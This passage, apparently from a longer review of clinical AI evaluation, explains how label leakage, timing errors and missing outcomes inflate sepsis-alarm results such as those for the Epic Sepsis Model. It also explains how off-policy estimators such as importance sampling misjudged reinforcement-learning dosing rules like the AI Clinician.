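Agniel and colleagues object to calling these effects noise, since they contain real information about patients. That is right for some purposes. For example, a manager can use the doctors' suspicions to predict how many beds the hospital will need. Those suspicions are a problem only when the tool is meant to tell doctors something they don't already know.

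### Wrong times, cancelled orders and patients who disappear

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 10:00 and types it in at 11:30. If the database keeps only the time of measurement, a replay gives the tool this reading 90 minutes before it would be available in live use. Late entry therefore makes alarms look earlier in simulation than they would be in live use.

Setting the onset of the disease too late has the same effect. Many developers use Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016, to decide when sepsis began. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read written versions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. An alarm five hours before the recorded onset would look impressive but come two hours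 after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment. They may have been quicker to suspect sepsis on paper than they would be on a busy ward.

Diagnosis codes are an extreme case, because coders finalise them only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, used MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database used to develop the AI Clinician. They trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital using only the codes from the same admission. All three had an AUROC of at least 0.97. The most predictive codes included those for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which come too late to serve as a warning.

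The database's documentation warns against using the codes this way. Even so, Ramadan and colleagues found them among the inputs in 37 of 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome within the same admission. They did not measure how much the codes inflated each result. They suspect the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but could not check.

Leakage can greatly inflate a model's test results. In *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation*, a paper on ovarian cancer, several models had an AUROC above 0.999 when they could use every numeric field. Their AUROC fell to about 0.70 after the researchers restricted the inputs to guard against leakage. Some of the lost fields may have been legitimately useful, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

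The design of a dataset can also let timing reveal the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common mistake, in which developers include data up to the onset of sepsis for patients who had it, but the entire stay for everyone else. The software can then score too high in testing by learning that a patient who has been in hospital for a long time, or who is coming off a ventilator, is probably in the group without sepsis.

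Some timestamps are wrong because MIMIC's curators deliberately shift patients' dates to protect their privacy. This does not systematically raise or lower the score, but it makes it harder to test whether a tool built on earlier patients still works on later ones.

The gap Zhao points out between the doses doctors order and the doses nurses give also affects sepsis alarms. A doctor may order antibiotics for suspected sepsis and cancel them an hour later when another explanation turns up. If the reference standard counts orders, the patient is wrongly counted as having sepsis, and a good tool looks less sensitive than it is, as it did with the 45 wrongly marked patients. If the tool also uses orders as input, it may flag the same patient and be scored as correct. For a dosing tool, counting undelivered doses as delivered tends to make high and low doses look more alike than they are, even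 without confounding.

A hospital's records can miss what happens to patients after they leave. For example, a man with early sepsis may go home from the emergency department and be diagnosed at another hospital the next day. The first hospital's record has no sepsis diagnosis, so a simulated test counts a correct alarm as false and underestimates the tool's specificity and positive predictive value.

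Deaths go missing in the same way. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* examined records of patients with advanced lung cancer. Of those whose deaths were missing, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying and 74% within four months. They had dropped out of the record because they were dying, but analysts would ordinarily treat them as having merely stopped attending. For patients on platinum drugs, the missing deaths lengthened estimated median survival by about half a month. When the researchers simulated a record that captured only 63.4% of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months. A tool that predicts death would look worse on such records, because some of its correct warnings would count as false. Missing deaths would also make a treatment look better than it was, especially if the patients who received it were more likely to die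 elsewhere.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Several of these faults affected the most closely studied sepsis alarm. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to a large share of American hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model combines data from the record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

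Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The sensitivity of 33% and positive predictive value of 12% mentioned earlier come from this study, which also reported an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alarms for 18% of all hospitalised patients, but it flagged a patient who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (7%).

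Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and it had set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The company had therefore built a model of when clinicians recognise sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Much of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 may have come from changing the reference standard, although sepsis may also have been harder to predict in Michigan's patients.

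Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment.

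| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of hospitalisations with sepsis, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When predictions made after that sign of treatment were excluded, the model did no better than guessing.

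Leakage explains only part of the drop. Less information is also available early in a stay. The typical septic patient had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the Epic model had gained from using the doctors' orders.

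The method may also have made the model look slightly worse than it was. The researchers used each hospitalisation's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days and so had many more chances to reach a high score. Some of the cut-offs may have been too early, because a lactate order doesn't always mean that a doctor suspects sepsis.

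An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that several organisations had studied the company's sepsis model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published findings that it helped patients. In one before-and-after study, Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after staff began to receive the model's alarms.

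Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that this result depends on billing codes and may reflect greater awareness of mild cases. For example, if a hospital records 100 severe cases, 20 of them fatal, and after a sepsis campaign also records 50 mild cases, one of them fatal, recorded mortality falls from 20% to 14% even though no additional patients were saved. Label noise can therefore distort a live study as well as a replay.

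*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of the first version of the Epic sepsis model. Differences between hospitals probably explain some of this variation. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

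These figures mostly no longer apply to hospitals that have upgraded. In 2022 Epic released a second version that combines many small decision trees, and each health system trains or adjusts it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's range fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when they counted only predictions made before any sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. By this measure, Epic has largely fixed the weakness that Kamran and colleagues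 found.

Most of the alarms were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

The improvement may also be somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers counted an infection as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. This rule keeps cancelled orders from creating cases, but it also means that untreated sepsis is never counted. The new version's alarms were live, so a doctor who saw one might order a culture and antibiotics, which would make it more likely that the patient was recorded as a case and the alarm counted as correct. The old version ran silently in the background, so its alarms could not have this effect. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider this kind of bias and point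 out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the bias was small.

They also had to leave out 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the health system. These patients met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count on file, and the new version gives no reliable score without one. At Michigan, where the share was highest, counting them as missed would cut sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Few of them would have gained much from an alarm, because they were already septic when they arrived or very soon after.

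Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals to avoid the influence of live alarms. They repeated the check for leakage and concluded that accuracy did not drop significantly before treatment. One result fits that conclusion less well: with Sepsis-3 as the reference standard, AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 when they counted only predictions before the first lactate order. Positive predictive value across thresholds improved with this restriction, so it may have changed the mix of patients as well as the information available to the model.

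### What the remedies fix

Clinicians can correct wrong diagnoses through chart review, which means reading the whole record, including the notes, and deciding what the patient had. This is slow, so researchers usually review a sample. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 records to check that their code applied the definitions correctly. A sample that size can expose a major programming error, but even if reviewers find no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. In the worked example, wrongly marking 5% of healthy patients was enough to cause most of the distortion.

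Reviewers can also disagree, and they can't see a sign that nobody wrote down. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, suggest three ways to set a reference standard when experts differ: a consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests, or what later happened to the patient. Experts with the same training may all make the same mistake. Later events can mislead too, since a patient cured by early antibiotics may look like someone who never had sepsis.

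Another option is to score the tool against several reference standards. Dutta and colleagues used three definitions, each designed for a different purpose.

| Definition | Main purpose | Cases recorded | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

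(The last column is close to average precision.) With the same patients and the same tool, a company could advertise an AUROC of 0.94 and a critic could cite 0.85. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alarms were most often right under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition produces the most cases. Reporting all three results prevents anyone from choosing the most convenient figure, but it doesn't settle which patients had sepsis. All three definitions depend on tests or treatments that clinicians chose to order, so a patient whom nobody investigated can go uncounted under all of them.

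Time-stamped snapshots prevent a simulated test from giving the tool information before it was recorded. The hospital saves what its database contained at each moment, and the replay gives the tool only that data. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time each item entered the system, and stating in the paper when each kind of input becomes available. A flag marking a diagnosis as present on admission does not show that the diagnosis was in the record at that time, because coders add the flag afterwards.

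Many old databases can't be used to reconstruct a patient's record as it stood at a given time. MIMIC, for example, has no log of changes to diagnosis codes. A silent trial avoids this problem because the tool can read only what exists at the time, though live data has its own gaps. Even an accurate snapshot can reflect what the doctor already suspects. If a doctor orders a blood culture at noon, the tool can correctly see the order at noon, but the order itself suggests that the doctor suspects an infection. Researchers therefore also need an earlier cut-off, like the one Kamran and colleagues used.

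Sensitivity analysis means repeating the calculation under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. Moving the cut-off is one example. Another is to correct the score for known errors in the labels. Suppose a chart review has established the error rates in the worked example, so that testers know how many patients belong in each cell of the table. If Se is the tool's true sensitivity and Sp its true specificity, then:

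- the share of recorded cases that it flags is (70 × Se + 45 × (1 − Sp)) / 115
- the share of recorded non-cases that it flags is (30 × Se + 855 × (1 − Sp)) / 885

For the accurate tool these shares were 58.7% and 12.7%. Solving the two equations gives 90% for both Se and Sp, which is correct.

The equations assume that the tool's errors are independent of the record's, so they fail for the imitating tool. It flagged 90% of recorded cases and 10% of recorded non-cases, and putting those figures in gives a true sensitivity of 144%. Because that is impossible, testers can tell that the tool has learned the record's mistakes. If a tool had learned only some of them, the equations could give a believable figure that was still too high. To detect that overestimate, someone would have to check what the patients with missing or wrong diagnoses really had, and how many of them the tool flagged.

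## Estimating from old records how an untried treatment rule would have done

When a record gives the wrong diagnosis, a reviewer can at least look for the true one. A recommended dose has no such answer to check against, because the record shows only what happened under the dose the doctor gave. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between asking "what will happen?" and "what should be done?"

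Off-policy evaluation is the usual way to estimate from old records how an untried treatment rule would have done. In this field, a policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each kind of patient. Researchers take records of patients whom doctors treated under one policy, their own habits, and estimate how similar patients would have fared on average under another. They can't use the method to determine what would have happened to any one patient.

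### One decision

Confounding by indication is the distortion that arises when sicker patients get more treatment. Suppose a drug lowers mortality from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones, and doctors give it to a fifth of the mild cases and four fifths of the severe ones.

| | Got the drug | Did not get it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mild cases | 20, of whom 1 died | 80, of whom 8 died |
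| 100 severe cases | 80, of whom 32 died | 20, of whom 10 died |
| Total | 100, of whom 33 died | 100, of whom 18 died |

Mortality is 33% with the drug and 18% without it, although the drug helped both groups.

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving some patients more weight than others. To estimate what would happen if everyone got the drug, researchers keep only the patients who got it and give more weight to those whose kind of case was treated less often. Doctors treated one in five mild cases, so each treated mild case counts as five. They treated four in five severe cases, so each treated severe case counts as 1.25. The weighted deaths come to 5 × 1 + 1.25 × 32 = 45 among 200 patients, or 22.5%, which is correct. For a rule that never gives the drug, the same calculation gives 30%, which is also correct.

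This works only because staff recorded which cases were severe. If they hadn't, all 200 patients would look alike, doctors would appear to have treated half of them at random, and every weight would be 2. Estimated mortality would then be 33% for treating everyone and 18% for treating nobody, so treating nobody would wrongly appear to be the better rule.

Hospital data leave out some important reasons for treatment decisions. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, trained sepsis software that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours of life. The researchers point out that some families had decided, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary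 measures, and that the data did not include those decisions.

Importance sampling also needs overlap: doctors must sometimes have given each kind of patient the treatment that the rule recommends for them. If no mild case had ever received the drug, the records would have contained no such patients to give extra weight to.

### Ten decisions in a row

A patient with septic shock needs a new dosing decision every few hours, so researchers multiply together the weights from all the decisions:

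w = Π [e(a, s) / b(a, s)]

Here s is the patient's state at one decision and a is the treatment the doctors gave. The new rule would give that treatment in that state with probability e, and doctors would give it with probability b. The symbol Π means that the fractions for all the decisions are multiplied together. If R is a patient's outcome and N is the number of patients, the estimated value of the rule is:

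Σ(w × R) / N

Researchers have to estimate b as well, for example by counting how often doctors gave each treatment in each state. If their estimate is wrong, the weights are wrong too.

Most dosing tools recommend a single dose, so e is 1 when the doctors gave that dose and 0 when they didn't. A single disagreement therefore gives the patient's whole record a weight of 0. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time at each of ten decisions, about one record in 1,024 follows the rule throughout, and that record gets a weight of 1,024. A test set of 3,417 patients would contain about three such records. If it happened to contain five, all from patients who survived, and survival scored 100 points, the estimated value would be about 150, even though the highest possible score is 100.

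Weighted importance sampling prevents impossible scores by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

Σ(w × R) / Σw

This method needs the same assumptions about recorded reasons and overlap. Its drawback is bias in small samples. With only one matching record, for example, the estimate is that patient's outcome. The bias shrinks as matching records accumulate.

The effective sample size measures how much information the weighted records contain:

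(Σw)² / Σ(w²)

If ten patients have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 10, the effective sample size is 20² / 110, or about 3.6, so the eleven records hold about as much information as 3.6 equally weighted ones. In the example of the mild and severe cases, the 100 treated patients have an effective sample size of 64.

With real sepsis records, the loss of usable patients can be drastic. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a dosing rule on MIMIC-III, with a set-up close to the AI Clinician's. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were co-authors. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, on average only 25 had received the recommended doses throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for a typical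 stay. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

The unweighted estimates in this study were wrong by many orders of magnitude, on a scale from −100 to 100. The weighted estimates looked sensible, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that unweighted errors this large are a reason to distrust the weighted estimates too. They recommend always checking how the weights are distributed.

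### Estimates that use a model

Another approach is to build a model of how patients move between states and run the new rule inside it. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the equation behind this, in which the value of being in one state depends on the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = r + γ × Σ [P(s′) × V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, P(s′) is the probability that the recommended treatment moves the patient from state s to state s′, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. For example, an unstable patient on the recommended dose might have a 70% chance of recovering by the next block, a 10% chance of dying and a 20% chance of staying unstable. If recovery scores 100 and death scores −100, with no discount, the value of the unstable state is V = 70 − 10 + 0.2V. This gives V = 75, which corresponds to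 87.5% survival.

A model-based estimate can use every record, including those in which doctors departed from the rule, so it varies much less from one sample to the next. But it assumes that the model is right about treatments doctors rarely gave, and that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Software that searches a flawed model for the best treatment also tends to choose treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. On the scale that Gottesman and colleagues used, the doctors' results scored about 30, and a rule under which nobody died would score about 50. Their model gave the learned rule about 70, a score that would require no deaths and stays less than half the usual length.

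Doubly robust estimation starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the records that match the rule. For a single decision the formula is:

Σ [M(s) + w × (R − M(s, a))] / N

M(s) is the outcome the model predicts under the new rule, and M(s, a) is the outcome it predicts under the treatment the patient got. For a series of decisions, researchers apply the same correction at each step, working backward from the last one.

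Suppose a rule gives everyone a high dose. Doctors gave that dose to 50 of 100 similar patients, and 35 of the 50 survived. If the model predicts 80% survival on the high dose, that means 40 survivors among the 50, five more than actually survived. Each of these patients has a weight of 2, so the correction is 2 × (−5) / 100, and the estimate falls from 80% to 70%. If instead the model correctly predicts 70% but the researchers use a weight of 3 by mistake, the correction is zero and the estimate is still 70%, so the method works as long as either the model or the weights are right.

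Both are unreliable when the records omit a reason for treatment. Zhao recommends reporting results from several estimators along with the effective sample size, and using agreement between the estimators as a check while still examining the assumptions they share.

How patients are grouped into states can matter as much as the choice of estimator. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering program, learned a dosing rule, and then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new rules agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original rule was 14%. Either most of these rules were wrong about a large share of patients, or the choice of dose made little difference.

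### How the AI Clinician earned its score

The AI Clinician paper is the best-known use of these methods in medicine. Komorowski and colleagues set up the problem like this:

| Part of the problem | In the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| State | One of 750 groups, based on 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and age |
| Action | One of 25 combinations: five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor |
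| Reward | 100 points if the patient survived 90 days, −100 if not |
| Training data | 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston |
| Data for choosing the best version | The other 20% |
| Test data | 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals |

The developers counted how often patients moved from each state to each other state after each action. They dropped any transition seen fewer than five times, so that the tool would recommend only fairly familiar treatments. The software calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward. The developers built 500 versions, each with a different grouping of patients, and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. Choosing the best of 500 tends to inflate the winner's score on the data used to choose it, which is a good reason for the separate test at other hospitals. Those hospitals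 had no 90-day follow-up, so the developers used death in hospital as the outcome there instead.

They scored the tool by weighted importance sampling. To avoid discarding nearly every patient, they treated it as if it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and chose among the other 24 actions the remaining 1% of the time. This keeps every weight above zero, but if doctors give two doses equally often, giving a patient the other dose instead of the recommended one still divides that patient's weight by about 2,400. Most of the patients who would have been discarded therefore barely affect the estimate.

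In the test hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring the discount, these scores would mean that about 8% of patients died under the AI Clinician and about 22% under the doctors. This conversion is rough, since 16.4% actually died in hospital. An improvement of that size would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed, and they discussed only the value of a small reduction.

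The tool recommended less fluid than doctors gave and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre that supported the work, went further than the paper, announcing that the system matched or beat the human doctor's decision "98% of the time". Off-policy evaluation cannot support a claim about individual decisions, because it compares averages and nobody observed what would have happened to each patient on the other dose.

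### The rule that treated nobody

Komorowski and colleagues also scored a rule that never gave fluid or vasopressors. In most of their 500 versions, this rule scored better than the doctors. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues wrote that this result "does not pass the smell test".

Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same result in their own experiments and explained it. Only patients who got neither treatment match the rule, and they were mostly the least ill. If 300 of 1,000 patients went untreated and 15 of them died, the weighted estimate can be near 5% mortality, even if 210 of the other 700 died. In principle, any very sick patient who went untreated should get an enormous weight, which would raise the estimate. But doctors almost never leave such patients untreated, so the records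 contain few or none of them, and the estimate mainly reflects how healthier patients fare.

Lack of overlap can also distort what the software learns. Some of the rules that Gottesman and colleagues trained recommended minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the software learned to associate aggressive treatment with death. It had almost no examples of withholding treatment, and therefore no evidence that withholding it was worse.

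Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited from the same weakness. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors, but it got almost no weight in the tool's score if the tool would have recommended a different treatment. A tool could therefore score better if its recommendations differed from the doctors' decisions in the hardest cases.

The developers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the never-treat score was meaningless, because the estimator had in effect considered only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician's score had the same flaw. A tool that exploited this flaw would mostly recommend no treatment, they argued, but the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.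 They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

The first argument shows that the AI Clinician differs from the never-treat rule, but not that its score is sound. The doses came from the model of how patients change, while the bias arises afterwards, when researchers decide which records count. A tool can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still get its score from a few unrepresentative records. On the second argument, 5% is reasonable support for one decision but very little for a series. If doctors agreed with the tool 5% of the time, five agreements in a row would happen in about one in 3.2 million records. The effective sample size would have been the most useful figure here, but neither the paper nor the reply to Jeter and colleagues reports it.

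Gottesman and colleagues also examined Komorowski and colleagues' other evidence, that patients did best when their doses matched the tool's. A plot of mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended dose forms a U, lowest where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues got that curve from a rule they had trained themselves, but also from a rule that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. This happens because most doses are small and the very large ones go to the sickest patients, whose doses are therefore far from almost any modest recommendation. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged a further problem, that their version of the plot averaged the gaps over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as having received the recommended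 amount.

### What else the critics disputed

Some of the objections were more medical than statistical. Jeter and colleagues objected to four-hour blocks because vasopressors act almost immediately. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start the drug, and the pressure can recover. The block may then record a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and the software may learn that people with normal blood pressure need the drug. They also objected that rewarding only survival did not teach the tool that low blood pressure calls for treatment.

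Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. They defended the reward, and several randomised trials supported them. In those trials, treatments that improved a short-term measurement, such as blood pressure or oxygen levels, did not improve survival and sometimes reduced it.

Jeter and colleagues had also rebuilt the tool, because they could not yet get the original code. They trained their version on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and divided the records into one-hour blocks. They showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while this version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues fairly replied that the rebuilt tool was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient's chart proves little about either model.

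In their one new test, the developers generated 2.5 million virtual patients from their model, treated them as doctors would have, and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This close match shows that the model reproduces average mortality under the doctors' doses, but the doubt was about what would happen under the tool's doses.

Both sides reached the same practical conclusion, and the reply describes the tool as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and calls for prospective testing. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which several of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote in 2019, suggests that readers of such studies first ask whether the software had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions.

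### Where the AI Clinician stands now

The developers have since worked on the tool's safety. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and compared the tool's recommendations with doctors' decisions in old records. In three of the situations, fewer of the tool's recommendations were hazardous, and in the fourth there was no significant difference. This kind of check can only find hazards that experts have defined, but it avoids much of the difficulty of off-policy evaluation because they can judge a dose hazardous without knowing what the patient's outcome would have been.

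Imperial College London planned to follow its registered silent trial with a bedside study, *AI Clinician XP2*. The study would run the tool in real time in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. It was meant to test whether this is feasible before a large randomised trial that would look for better outcomes. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but Imperial last updated the registry entry in February of that year, and the registry now lists its status as unknown. The score of 84.5 is still an estimate from old records, eight years after the paper appeared.

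In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that for some frail patients sepsis is the natural end of life, and that current models can't distinguish these patients from those whom treatment could save. Counting every death in the historical data as a failure pushes software towards more aggressive care. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, but had to infer withdrawal from the records by looking for patients who died soon after their vasopressors stopped.

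### Checking the estimates against a known answer

Two lines of research have compared estimates of this kind with the truth. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) built *EpiCare*, a benchmark of simulated patients who need a series of treatments. Researchers can run a rule on as many of these patients as they like, measure how well it performs, and compare that with an estimate made from recorded data alone. Hargrave and colleagues tested five ways of learning a rule and five common off-policy estimators.

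Several estimators that are standard in medical research performed inadequately. The learned rules could beat the simulated standard of care when data were plentiful, but not with the amounts that medical studies usually have. These failures are informative because they occurred in a controlled simulation, without the mistyped times and missing diagnoses of a real hospital. The simulation does not show how large the errors would be for real septic patients, since they depend on how long treatment lasts and how far the rule departs from normal practice.

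The RCT-DUPLICATE project compares studies of old records with randomised trials. In its 2023 paper, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues tried to reproduce 32 trials of medicines using real patients' insurance claims. For each trial, they chose patients who would have qualified, compared those who started one treatment with those who started the other, and adjusted for recorded differences.

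| | All 32 trials | 16 that the records could imitate closely | 16 that they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

So studies of old records can give answers very close to a trial's despite confounding by indication, if the question is well defined and the data are suitable. However, the researchers divided the trials into two groups only after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the contrast. Some of the disagreement between the records and the trials comes from differences in the patients or in how they took the medicine, rather than from error in the records.

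Comparing two drugs from records is still much easier than evaluating a sepsis dosing tool. The patients in these studies faced a single choice between treatments, and thousands of people had made each choice. A dosing tool makes a new choice every few hours, for patients whose condition is changing and whose doctors are reacting to things they may not write down. It also recommends a sequence of choices that perhaps no doctor has ever made. Good agreement in RCT-DUPLICATE is a reason to take record-based comparisons of two drugs seriously, but it is weak evidence that an estimate based on a product of ten weights is accurate.

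### Newer sepsis rules

One response has been to ask a narrower question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to decide only when to add vasopressin, a second drug, for patients already on noradrenaline. Because the rule covers only the decision to start one drug, far more records can match it. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. It scored better than the doctors by weighted importance sampling. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower among patients whose treatment resembled its advice. The adjustment makes this more convincing than a raw U-shaped curve. But the rule differs from doctors in more than half of all patients, which is a large change. A randomised trial of it would have a fairly simple design,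 comparing earlier vasopressin with usual care.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, examined more than the average score. Their tool finds similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under each of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and recommends the combination with the lowest estimated risk. Its recommendations stay fairly close to ordinary practice, as Gottesman and colleagues had advised, matching doctors on 68% of fluid decisions and 91% of vasopressor decisions.

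On 6,928 patients kept out of training, the tool scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors by weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The researchers then scored complex cases separately, using several definitions of complexity.

| Group of patients | Tool's estimated advantage over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Suitable treatments varied widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
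| Abnormal signs in several organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Many suitable treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Severe organ failure | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

None of the negative figures is clearly below zero on its own. But in the first two complex groups, the tool's advantage was significantly smaller than in other patients. Doctors are likely to want advice in exactly these cases, and the overall score alone would have hidden the weakness.

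Sivaraman and colleagues tested what happens when doctors can choose whether to follow the tool. They gave written versions of complex cases to 228 American critical-care physicians, after five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the tool's single recommendation would have achieved 31.8%, so its advice in hard cases was also poor by the experts' ratings, which did not depend on importance sampling. Yet physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time.

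The gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, so the advice may not have helped. But it clearly did far less harm than the tool's own score would suggest. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, and those choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. Some wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. They also picked the exact recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and about as readily when it was poor as when it was good, so they were not simply resistant to bad advice.

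## Simulated patients, simulated clinicians and simulated wards

Off-policy evaluation can only reweight records of what doctors have already done. A simulator can generate a response to any dose, including one no patient has received, but the response may be wrong. Researchers have checked some simulators against reality much more closely than others.

### Virtual patients with diabetes

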